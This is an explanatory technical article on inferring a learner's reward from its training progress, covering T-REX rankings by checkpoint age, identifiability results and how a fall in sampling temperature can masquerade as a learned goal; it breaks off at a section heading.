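# Comparing early and late checkpoints at equal randomness when inferring a learner's reward from its progress

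## How a reward is inferred from a learner's progress

Progress-based reward inference is a method for working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how its behaviour changes during training. An observer records the agent, or learner, early and late in training, assumes that the later behaviour is better by the learner's own standard, and looks for a reward under which that is true. But learners usually also become less random as they train, so the inferred reward may reflect the fall in randomness and have little to do with any goal. Comparing early and late behaviour at equal randomness is an attempt to remove that difference before inferring the reward. The ideas behind this comparison come from inverse reinforcement learning, imitation learning and research on language models that reason, but there appears to be no standard protocol that combines them.

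### Basic terms

A learner's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A delivery robot in a corridor with three doors, for example, might choose the left door 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the right one 9%. A reward is a number for each situation, or for each action in it, and training pushes the learner towards a high total. The robot might earn one point per parcel delivered. A trajectory is the record of one run, such as corridor, left door, storeroom, parcel. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training, for example after the robot's hundredth practice run.

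A policy gives each available action a score, called a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, it exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the robot's three doors the 67%, 24% and 9% above. Temperature is a number the policy divides the logits by before exponentiating them. A temperature of 0.5 raises the left door's probability to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%, but the doors stay in the same order.

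Entropy measures how spread out the choices are. For probabilities $p$ it equals $-\sum p \ln p$, measured in nats. The robot's choice has an entropy of 0.83 nats at temperature 1 and 0.44 nats at temperature 0.5. The maximum for three doors is 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. In the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) distinguishes the entropy of single actions from that of whole trajectories, tokens and complete responses, and warns that they are not interchangeable. Taricco also uses "temperature", as is common, to mean the weight that the training objective puts on entropy. That weight affects what policy the learner acquires, whereas the temperature defined above affects how actions are sampled from an existing policy.

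Action noise is randomness that comes from outside the policy. If a controller overrides the robot on one step in ten and picks a door at random, the left door's share drops from 67% to 63% although the policy's logits are unchanged. The *preference comparisons* module of imitation, a software library for reward learning, adds this kind of noise by collecting behaviour from a mixture of the learner's policy and a random policy. If the learner's policy is deterministic, all the randomness in the choice of actions comes from the random policy.

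### What improvement can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward from an agent's behaviour. In its standard form, the agent is an expert whose behaviour is already close to the best possible. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) replaces the expert with an agent that is still learning, and assumes only that its policy improves over time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) formalises this setting. The observer receives the policy's parameters at a series of points in training, with a set of trajectories for each, and seeks the reward that explains every step from one policy to the next. Some versions give the observer less information about the policy but require more knowledge of the learning process. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the observer has only trajectories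 and must know the learner's learning rate (the size of its updates), which must be small.

How much an observer can infer about a learner's reward depends on the mistakes the learner makes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves results for two models of a learner. One is the no-regret learner, whose average shortfall per step against the best policy shrinks towards zero. An observer can infer this learner's preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing else about the reward. The proof considers a learner that always picks the same action. This is optimal if that action has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, but it is also optimal if all actions have the same reward, so no observer can tell the two reward functions apart.

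Their other model is a Boltzmann learner, which picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat{R}_t(a))$, where $\hat{R}_t$ is the learner's estimate of the reward at time $t$ and $\beta$ is a fixed inverse temperature. This learner chooses a nearly-as-good action more often than a bad one, so its mistakes carry information about the reward. To estimate the reward, the observer counts how often each action occurs, takes logarithms of the frequencies and divides by $\beta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the error of this estimate, provided the learner's estimates converge to the true reward. The bound loosens as the rarest action becomes rarer.

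Dividing by $\beta$ only makes sense if the observer knows $\beta$ and it is constant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues remark that a $\beta$ that grows without limit could model exploration, since the learner would begin with nearly random choices and end with nearly fixed ones. But their guarantees are for a constant $\beta$. A learner whose randomness falls during training is closer to the growing $\beta$ case, which the guarantees don't cover.

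### T-REX

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX). The method takes a set of trajectories ranked from worst to best and requires neither the learner's parameters nor its actions.

A neural network takes in one state $s$ at a time and outputs a predicted reward $\hat{r}(s)$. The sum of these outputs over a trajectory is that trajectory's predicted return. Training adjusts the network so that trajectories higher in the ranking have higher predicted returns. For two trajectories $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, with $\tau_j$ ranked above $\tau_i$, the model's probability for the correct order is

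$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat{r}(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat{r}(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat{r}(s)}$$

and the loss is the sum of $-\log P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j)$ over all ranked pairs. This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary two-way classifier, in which, as imitation's *Preference Comparisons* page puts it, the difference in returns is the logit. If the better trajectory has a predicted return of 3 and the worse one a return of 1, the probability is 88% and the loss 0.13. With equal returns the loss is 0.69, and with the two returns swapped it is 2.13.

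A ranking can rule out rewards that plain demonstrations cannot. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every set of demonstrations, but a single ranked pair excludes it. A reward that explains why one run is better than another can also favour behaviour better than the best run in the set, which is how a policy trained on it may outperform the demonstrator.

T-REX trains on snippets, which are short stretches cut from the trajectories. For their robot tasks, Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets and ranked the snippets in each pair in the same order as the trajectories they came from (for most of their Atari games, they also restricted where the snippets could start). Some of these rankings are wrong, because a snippet from a worse trajectory can be better than one from a better trajectory, but the method produces a large training set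 from a few trajectories. They trained five networks on different random pairs to limit overfitting.

The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a new policy learns by trial and error to collect as much of the inferred reward as it can. Brown and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy's reward was the average output of the five networks, after normalisation, plus a control penalty that discourages large forces at the robot's joints. The penalty did not come from the ranking, and Brown and colleagues found that a policy trained on it alone does not move forward.

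### Ranking by age alone

Most of the T-REX experiments used rankings by true return. One experiment used rankings by checkpoint age instead, which makes T-REX a case of progress-based reward inference.

The learners were three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, which each had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues trained each robot with PPO on the true reward for 500 training steps, saved a checkpoint every 5 steps, and generated one trajectory of 1,000 time steps from each checkpoint. They sorted the trajectories by true return, kept only the worst, and grouped them into overlapping "stages" of increasing quality. For HalfCheetah, stage 1 holds the worst 9 trajectories and stage 3 the worst 24. For the time-ordered test, they ranked the trajectories in these same sets from earliest to latest.

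The table gives the distance that the resulting policies travelled, averaged over 25 trials (five PPO runs with five trajectories each).

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 |
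| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

Ranking by age produced a policy better than the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases and better than the true ranking did in four. The advantages over the true ranking are hard to distinguish from chance. The lead in HalfCheetah stage 1 is about one standard deviation, and the 154.67 in stage 3 has a standard deviation of 57.43. In Ant stage 2 both rankings failed badly. Brown and colleagues link the failure under the true ranking to a weak correlation between Ant's inferred reward and its true one. They also write that the time-ordered policies outperform two imitation methods everywhere except in Ant stage 2, but their appendix shows that one of those methods, generative adversarial imitation learning, also did better in Hopper stage 3, reaching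 12.63 against the time-ordered policy's 11.17.

The true reward also affected this test, because it determined which trajectories were in the set. An observer who knew only each checkpoint's age could not have made that selection. The selection may not have helped, however. A late checkpoint enters a set of worst runs only if its run went badly, and ranking by age then puts this bad run near the top. Each checkpoint had only one run, so luck could also affect the result. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) makes the general point that, in data pooled from unidentified policies, a poor outcome may come from a poor policy or from chance in the environment. Ranking by age has an advantage here, because an unlucky run does not change a checkpoint's place in the order.

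A ranking by age will contain some pairs in the wrong order, because learners sometimes get worse for a while. Brown and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on Hopper stage 1 by starting with the true ranking and randomly swapping neighbouring trajectories, with nine runs for each level of error. T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrongly ordered pairs, or around 5 of the 36 pairs that nine trajectories form. In a rougher test, crowd workers compared videos of eight Atari games. They agreed with the true order on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the best demonstration in five games.

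### What a good policy proves about the reward

The robots' success shows that a reward inferred from age alone can be good enough to train on. It is also evidence that the networks picked up more than some by-product of training. The control penalty by itself does not make a robot run, so the signal to move forward had to come from the inferred reward.

Two of the Atari results, both from rankings by true score, show that a policy can perform well even when the inferred reward is inaccurate. In Q\*bert the inferred reward tracked the true score poorly, yet the policy averaged 32,346 points, compared with 800 for the best demonstration. It did so by repeatedly luring an enemy over the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong the inferred reward favoured longer games. A player who loses more slowly also plays for longer, so game length may well have risen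 with rank, and the network had no information showing that length was irrelevant. The Pong policy still beat the best demonstration, with an average of −2 against −6.

The loss makes this kind of mistake easy. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as speed, height and tilt, and let $\Phi_i$ and $\Phi_j$ be the totals of those features over two trajectories. Differentiating the loss for the pair shows that each training update moves the weights in the direction

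$$(1 - P)\,(\Phi_j - \Phi_i)$$

where $P$ is the model's current probability for the correct order. A feature gains weight if it is more common in the higher-ranked trajectory, whatever the cause. When the ranking is by age, every property that rises steadily during training qualifies, and every property that falls steadily gets a negative weight.

A confound here is a factor that changes along with the learner's pursuit of a goal and could by itself make late trajectories differ from early ones. The tolerance for 15% wrong pairs does not protect against a confound, because training averages out the errors from random swaps but not a bias that affects every pair in the same way. A confound can be present even when the ranking is perfectly correct, as it was in Pong. Brown later studied this family of problems with Tien, He and colleagues in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in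 Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), which includes benchmark tasks for studying them.

Randomness is a likely confound in the time-ordered experiment, and the paper does not rule it out. Brown and colleagues report using a public implementation of PPO with its default settings, but they do not say whether the robots took sampled actions or the policy's single most probable action, or whether action noise was equal across checkpoints. For robots like these, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve whose width changes with training, so early and late checkpoints can differ in randomness even without added noise. Settling the matter would require checking the rollout settings in Brown and colleagues' released code.

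Four controls address this confound or ones close to it:

- Same temperature: the observer draws new trajectories from both checkpoints with the logits divided by the same number.
- Same entropy: the observer adjusts the temperature of one checkpoint until its choices are as spread out, in nats, as those of the other.
- Same action noise: the observer runs both checkpoints under the same outside disturbance, such as a 5% chance of a random action, which is the quantity that D-REX, the successor to T-REX on the *D-REX Project Page*, varies on purpose to create its rankings.
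- Same time window: the observer compares snippets only if they come from the same range of steps within an episode.

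## How a fall in randomness can look like a goal

A learner that becomes less random picks its favourite actions more often. A method that rewards whatever became more common during training will then give those actions a high reward, even if the learner's preferences never changed. For a softmax policy like the delivery robot's, which turns logits into probabilities, the size of this effect follows from the definitions. The derivation applies elementary algebra to the T-REX loss and is not a published result.

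### The reward inferred when only temperature falls

In the simplest case there are two checkpoints and each trajectory is a single choice. The observer draws one action from the early policy $\pi_E$ and one from the late policy $\pi_L$, and ranks the late action higher. If the pair consists of actions $a$ and $b$, the probability that $a$ is the late one is

$$\frac{\pi_L(a)\,\pi_E(b)}{\pi_L(a)\,\pi_E(b)+\pi_E(a)\,\pi_L(b)}$$

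T-REX models this probability as $\exp \hat{r}(a)$ divided by $\exp \hat{r}(a) + \exp \hat{r}(b)$. The two expressions agree for every pair of actions if, up to an added constant,

$$\hat{r}(a) = \log \frac{\pi_L(a)}{\pi_E(a)}$$

A cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches this log-ratio. T-REX assigns rewards to states, not actions, but the result still holds if each action leads to a different state, as the robot's doors lead to different rooms. If the observer sees the actions in longer trajectories, the environment's probabilities cancel and the log-ratios of the individual steps add up.

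Now suppose the learner gives action $a$ in state $s$ a score $Q(s,a)$ and samples at temperature $T$, so that

$$\pi_T(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/T)}{Z_T(s)}, \qquad Z_T(s) = \sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/T)$$

If the scores stay the same and only the temperature moves, from $T_{early}$ to $T_{late}$, the log-ratio is

$$\log \frac{\pi_L(a|s)}{\pi_E(a|s)} = \left(\frac{1}{T_{late}} - \frac{1}{T_{early}}\right) Q(s,a) - \log \frac{Z_{late}(s)}{Z_{early}(s)}$$

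The last term is the same for every action in a state, so within a state the inferred reward is the old scores times a constant. The constant is positive if the temperature fell and zero if it stayed the same. If the temperature rose, the constant is negative, and the observer concludes that the learner is moving away from the actions it prefers. But the last term differs between states, so it can affect how the observer compares whole trajectories.

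Continuous actions behave in the same way. Suppose a robot draws each action from a bell curve whose mean $\mu$ stays put while its width (standard deviation) shrinks from $\sigma_E$ to $\sigma_L$. Up to a constant, the log-ratio is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_L^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_E^2}\right)(a-\mu)^2$$

If the width halves from 1 to 0.5, this equals $-1.5\,(a-\mu)^2$. The observer infers a penalty for departing from what was already the robot's average action.

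### A sharpened learner and a learner with new preferences

In a small example, an early checkpoint gives three actions, A, B and C, logits of 1, 0.5 and 0. Training could then produce either of two late checkpoints. Learner S (for sharpened) has logits of 3, 1.5 and 0, which are three times the early ones, so it is the early learner at a temperature of one third. Learner P (for preference change) has logits of 1.5, 3 and 0. No rescaling of the early logits produces P, because the early learner prefers A to B and P prefers B to A.

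| | Early | Learner S | Learner P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.506 | 0.786 | 0.175 |
| Probability of B | 0.307 | 0.175 | 0.786 |
| Probability of C | 0.186 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Apparent reward of A, B, C | | 2, 1, 0 | 0.5, 2.5, 0 |

The last row is the log-ratio of late to early probabilities, shifted so that C has a reward of 0. For S it is exactly twice the early logits, as the formula predicts, because $1/T_{late} - 1/T_{early} = 3 - 1 = 2$. The observer would report that the learner is working towards A, with B as its second choice. But the early checkpoint already ranked A first and B second, and training didn't change the order. Entropy falls by 0.40 nats in both learners, so it doesn't help to tell them apart.

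The apparent reward for S could be correct. Suppose training rewards the three actions with 2, 1 and 0, and multiplies each action's probability by a factor proportional to the exponential of its reward. Starting from the early checkpoint, this also produces S. Training the learner only to be more certain of its choices, with no reward for A at all, would produce S too. Because both procedures give the same two checkpoints, no analysis of the checkpoints alone can tell which one was used.

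### When sharpening and a real change occur together

In practice a learner may change its preferences and become less random at the same time. If the score of each action also changes by some amount $D(s,a)$, the log-ratio becomes, up to a constant per state,

$$\frac{D(s,a)}{T_{late}} + \left(\frac{1}{T_{late}} - \frac{1}{T_{early}}\right) Q(s,a)$$

The first part reflects the change in preferences, and the second adds back the old ones. Learner P's apparent reward contains both. At a temperature of one third, its logits correspond to scores of 0.5, 1 and 0, so A and B have swapped scores. The change in preferences contributes −1.5, 1.5 and 0 to the apparent reward, and sharpening contributes 2, 1 and 0. In total, A's apparent reward is 0.5 higher than C's, even though A's score halved and its probability fell from 51% to 18%. This is because C's probability fell by a larger factor.

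A fall in temperature can hide a smaller change in the scores. Suppose B's score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the other scores stay the same, and the temperature falls to one third. The late logits are then 3, 2.25 and 0, and the apparent reward is 2, 1.75 and 0. The observer names A as the goal, although only B's score changed. If the temperature had not changed, the apparent reward would be 0, 0.25 and 0, and the observer would correctly name B. With this fall in temperature, B's score would have to rise by more than a third of a point for B to overtake A in the apparent reward.

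### Why reward size and temperature cannot be separated

An observer who knew both temperatures could undo the sharpening, but the policy alone isn't enough to work them out. The probabilities depend only on $Q/T$, so multiplying the scores and the temperature by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged. Learner S could have its old reward of 1, 0.5 and 0 with a lower temperature of one third, or it could want the same things three times as much, with a reward of 3, 1.5 and 0 and a temperature of 1.

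Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out which rewards fit a given policy when the agent makes many decisions in a row. Their agent maximises its total reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, so $\lambda$ plays the role of temperature. For a policy $\pi$, every reward of the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

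makes $\pi$ the best policy. Here $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The function $v$ gives the long-run value of each state, and the observer can choose it freely. Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers and the policy fixes $n(k-1)$ of them, which leaves $n$ free, one for each state.

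The count assumes that the observer knows $\lambda$. Otherwise $\lambda$ is one more free number, and multiplying $\lambda$ and $v$ by the same constant multiplies the whole reward by that constant. Some methods assume a value for $\lambda$. Cao and colleagues note that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used family of methods, implicitly sets $\lambda$ to 1 and treats the agent as short-sighted. Applying these assumptions separately to the two checkpoints in the example gives rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the early learner and 3, 1.5 and 0 for S. The difference is again the spurious 2, 1 and 0.

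More data can remove some of this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from two policies that serve the same reward under different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition for this, called "value-distinguishing". Two checkpoints of one learner do not usually meet it, because they share an environment and a discount factor. If the observer assumes that the reward stayed the same, they can work out the ratio of the two temperatures from the checkpoints, which is 3 for S, but the comparison is meant to test that assumption.

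For a single policy, not knowing the temperature is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that this happens exactly when one reward turns into the other through some combination of three operations:

- multiplying the reward by a positive constant;
- potential shaping, which adds a bonus for arriving in a state and takes it back on leaving;
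- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

Assuming the wrong temperature only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant, so their order stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for the Boltzmann model in which choices depend on an action's long-run value rather than its immediate reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) likewise describes the Boltzmann model as robust to an error of any size in the inverse temperature $\beta$. The model is not robust to even a small error in the discount factor.

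These guarantees do not extend to a comparison of two checkpoints. Suppose the observer assumes the same temperature $\hat{T}$ for both. The observer then estimates the early scores as $\hat{T}Q/T_{early}$ and the late scores as $\hat{T}Q/T_{late}$. Each estimate has the right order, so the error is harmless when each policy is considered alone. But the estimates differ by $\hat{T}(1/T_{late} - 1/T_{early})\,Q$, when the true difference is zero.

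### Methods that read a reward from policy updates

Three methods rely on a model of how the learner updates its policy rather than on rankings. Their assumptions differ, but none allows for a temperature that falls during training.

| Method | Update rule | Step size | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | Soft policy improvement | None, as each update goes all the way to the new policy | One constant, which the observer must know or guess |
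| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* | Gradient ascent on expected return | Known, or estimated along with the reward | No separate term |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* | REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm | Known and small | No separate term |

#### Soft policy improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner works out the long-run value of each action under its current policy $\pi_1$, including a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of later choices. The learner then adopts a new policy $\pi_2$, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by $\alpha$. Inverting this step gives the reward

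$$\bar{r}(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a|s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[ KL\big(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s')\big) \right]$$

where $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two policies are that equals zero if they are identical. If the learner follows the model and the observer knows $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and the environment's dynamics, this is the true reward up to potential shaping.

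The early policy appears only in the second term, which concerns the next state. If there is just one choice, the formula reduces to $\alpha \ln \pi_2$, and with $\alpha = 1$ it assigns learner S rewards of 3, 1.5 and 0, regardless of the early checkpoint. If there are later choices, sharpening also affects the second term. The divergence between the early learner and S is 0.24 nats, so with $\alpha = 1$ the formula adds $0.24\gamma$ to the reward of any action that is certain to lead to a state where the learner has sharpened this much. This term is correct if the learner follows the model with a constant $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ fell instead, the term is a spurious bonus for reaching states where the learner has become more certain.

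Jacq and colleagues tested the formula on a small grid world, using the exact policies and an $\alpha$ of 0.3. The learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.72, and a policy trained on the inferred reward reached the maximum of 5.68. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 state-action pairs per update and assumed an $\alpha$ of 0.7. The observer's policy still beat the learner's best for three of four learning algorithms. With soft policy iteration, for example, it scored 4.68 against the learner's 4.18. With Q-learning, the exception, it scored 3.65 against 3.99, a gap smaller than the spread between runs. Both terms of the formula are proportional to $\alpha$, so assuming the wrong constant value for $\alpha$ only rescales the reward. But the true $\alpha$ stayed at 0.3 throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it falls.

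One of the four learners is close to a test of falling randomness. Its policies were random interpolations between the uniform policy, which picks every action equally often, and the optimal one, so it did no actual learning. Moving from the uniform policy toward the optimal one makes the choices less random without reordering them. The observer's policy scored 3.95, and the learner's best averaged 1.76. The observer could infer a good reward from falling randomness because the underlying policy was already optimal for the true reward, a relationship that D-REX exploits by adding noise to a policy. If the underlying policy had been optimal for some other reward, the observer would presumably have inferred that reward instead. Jacq and colleagues did not test this.

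Jacq and colleagues also tested the method on four simulated robots trained with PPO, on a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed policy and 1 is its last. The observer scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. They suggest that Hopper often fell over early in training and that the observer mistook lying on the ground for something rewarding. These results are hard to attribute to the learner's progress alone, because the inferred reward starts as the log-probability of each action under a copy of the last observed policy. The method then fits this reward to the sequence of updates. The observer's own policy also starts as a copy of the learner's. Even without any information about progress, the initial reward would favour whatever the last policy did most often.

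#### Gradient ascent

LOGEL, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, drops the requirement that each policy be better than the one before. It assumes that the learner moves its policy parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most increases expected reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights $\omega$. The method chooses the weights that minimise

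$$\sum_t \left\| (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) - \eta_t\, G_t\, \omega \right\|^2$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and the matrix $G_t$ describes how the expected total of each feature responds to each parameter. If the observer does not know the learning rates, LOGEL alternates between estimating them and estimating the weights. Only the product of $\eta_t$ and $\omega$ matters to the fit, so a learner with a large reward and small steps looks the same as one with a small reward and large steps. The authors normalise the weights before comparing them with the true ones.

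Whether LOGEL infers a goal from a mere fall in randomness depends on what the observer can see. If an external schedule lowers the temperature and the observer reads the parameters directly, the parameters do not change and LOGEL correctly infers zero reward. More realistically, the observer has to estimate the parameters from trajectories. A copy of the policy without its own temperature can only reproduce the sharper choices with larger logits, and LOGEL then fits a reward to explain their growth.

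Such a reward exists for learner S. Suppose the parameters are the three logits and the observer treats the change from the early checkpoint to S as one gradient step. The gradient for each logit is $\pi_E(a)\,(r(a) - \bar{r})$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward under the early policy. Relative to their mean, the logits of A, B and C change by 1, 0 and −1. Dividing these changes by the early probabilities and rescaling the results so that A has reward 1 and C has reward 0 gives B a reward of 0.73. The rewards are spaced differently from the log-ratios, but the order is again A, B, C, and a change in temperature alone produced this order.

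The published tests do not isolate this problem. In a grid world with five kinds of terrain, LOGEL recovered the weights of four learners that used different algorithms, including Q-learning, which does not follow the policy gradient. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on one of these learners and needed more updates on two others. LOGEL also found a useful reward for the simulated robots Hopper and Reacher, although the Reacher policy learned more slowly with it. One Hopper feature was the squared size of the action. For a bell-curve policy, the average of that feature is the squared mean plus the variance, so it falls whenever the policy narrows. If the policy's width is one of the parameters, a negative weight on this feature can account for a fall in randomness, but a real penalty on large forces would show up in the same weight.

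#### REINFORCE with cloned policies

The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network. It assumes that the learner uses REINFORCE, which changes the parameters after each action by

$$\eta\,\gamma^t\, R(s_{t+1})\, \nabla \ln \pi(a_t|s_t,\theta)$$

A single trajectory gives little information about the policy behind it, so the method groups consecutive trajectories into bundles and trains one copy of the policy on each bundle. The reward network then learns to predict the change in parameters from one copy to the next. Its loss leaves out the learning rate, so the network's output includes it as a scaling factor. The inferred reward is normalised and rescaled before it is compared with the true one.

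They tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid with 5,000 trajectories in bundles of 15. A policy trained on the inferred reward earned an average of 57.8, compared with 57.5 for the learner's own policy. The first 50 bundles, from the first 750 episodes, were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. This is useful for an observer who wants an answer before training ends, but the learner's randomness may be changing quickly during those episodes.

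Bundling relies on the policy changing very little from one trajectory to the next. The paper's error bound for a bundle of $B$ trajectories includes the term $4\gamma(B-1)\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change between consecutive policies. A fall in temperature raises $\epsilon$ even if the preferences stay the same. With the paper's settings of $B = 15$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, the term is about 56,000 times $\epsilon$. The bounded quantity cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is less than about 0.00002. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiment, which did not vary the learner's temperature separately from its reward.

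### What an observer can guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what any observer could achieve, whatever the method. They measure the observer's error in three ways, from least to most demanding: the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward, the divergence between the Boltzmann policies that the inferred and true rewards produce, and the largest error in any single reward value. Their results are the same for problems with one state and with many.

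| Learner | Best action | Boltzmann policy | Every reward value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Guarantee | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann with fixed $\beta$ | Conjecture | Conjecture | Guarantee |

A guarantee here means that the observer's average error per step shrinks towards zero. For a no-regret learner with one state, the observer can achieve this by assigning a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. The observer then loses at most one unit more than the learner does.

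With one state, the guarantee for the Boltzmann learner on the most demanding measure already implies a bound on the first measure, because if every reward value is off by at most $x$, the action that looks best is at most $2x$ worse than the true best. Whether a better bound exists is still open. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound that contains the factor $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the probability of the rarest action, and conjecture one without that factor.

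That factor becomes a problem for an exploring learner whose $\beta$ grows during training. In the example, $\beta$ triples between the early checkpoint and S, and the probability of C falls from 0.186 to 0.039, which raises $1/\kappa$ from 5.4 to 25.6. If $\beta$ keeps growing, $1/\kappa$ grows exponentially and the learner's mistakes become too rare to count.

A changing $\beta$ also distorts the estimate, because the observer pools all the actions since the start of training. Suppose half of the observed actions come from the early checkpoint and half from S. The pooled frequencies of A, B and C are 0.646, 0.241 and 0.113, and their logarithms, shifted so that C is at 0, are 1.75, 0.76 and 0. The estimated scores of A and B are therefore in a ratio of 2.3 to 1, while the true ratio is 2 to 1. Dividing by a different $\beta$ cannot correct this, because it changes both scores by the same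 factor. The observer would have to estimate the reward separately for each stage of training, with the right $\beta$ for each.

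## Resampling both checkpoints at the same temperature

Trajectories recorded during training depend on the sampler settings used to generate them. If a schedule lowered the temperature during training, the late recordings are less random than the early ones even if the logits did not change. An observer who can load both checkpoints can discard the recordings and draw new trajectories from each under identical settings. The steps below adapt the way researchers compare language models before and after reinforcement learning. They are not a published protocol for reward inference.

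### Drawing the new samples

1. Load both checkpoints and switch off any exploration schedule that training used.
2. Give both the same temperature.
3. Give both the same truncation settings, or none. Top-k sampling allows only the k highest-scoring actions or tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Top-p sampling allows only the smallest set of top-scoring ones whose probabilities add up to at least p.
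4. Give both the same prompts or start states, and the same length limit.
5. Draw several samples from each checkpoint for every prompt, and compare the checkpoints prompt by prompt.
6. Repeat at several temperatures, including 1, the only one at which the samples follow the policy's own probabilities.

A change in temperature alone can make a fixed model look as if it had learned. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a test of DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, on three sets of competition mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 39.87% at a temperature of 0.1, 41.38% at 0.5, 41.69% at 0.75, 28.88% at 1 and zero at 1.5. An observer who compared a recording made at 1 with a later one made at 0.75 would see a gain of about 13 points, even though the model's weights had not changed. The accuracies at the three lowest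 temperatures are too close to rank, since the test drew only one response per problem and each problem set had a different best temperature.

Some training methods use several temperatures on purpose. *TGRL* (2026) describes one that pairs a low reference temperature with a higher exploration temperature. In one experiment, the reference temperature was 0.3 and the exploration temperature varied across runs from 0.8 to 1.6. Resampling both checkpoints at the same temperature removes such differences. Suppose the early checkpoint from the earlier example kept its logits while a schedule lowered its temperature to one third. The recordings would yield the same apparent reward as learner S's, but the new samples would give all three actions the same reward.

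Identical settings can still affect the two checkpoints differently. With a top-p of 0.95, the early checkpoint in the example keeps all three actions. In learner S, the probabilities of A and B add up to 0.961, so the sampler drops C. Without truncation, S would choose C about 4% of the time. With it, the observer never sees S choose C, and the reward the observer infers for C falls without limit.

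A shared length limit can cause the same problem. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared DeepScaleR with its base model, before reinforcement learning, on the same 1,000 prompts. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the base model's responses and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and a response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong. At about 32,000 tokens, the shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%. A reward inferred from samples taken under the shorter limit could partly be a reward for finishing within the limit. Yang also found that adding prompts increases statistical power far more than drawing more samples per prompt.

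### Why equal temperature is not equal randomness

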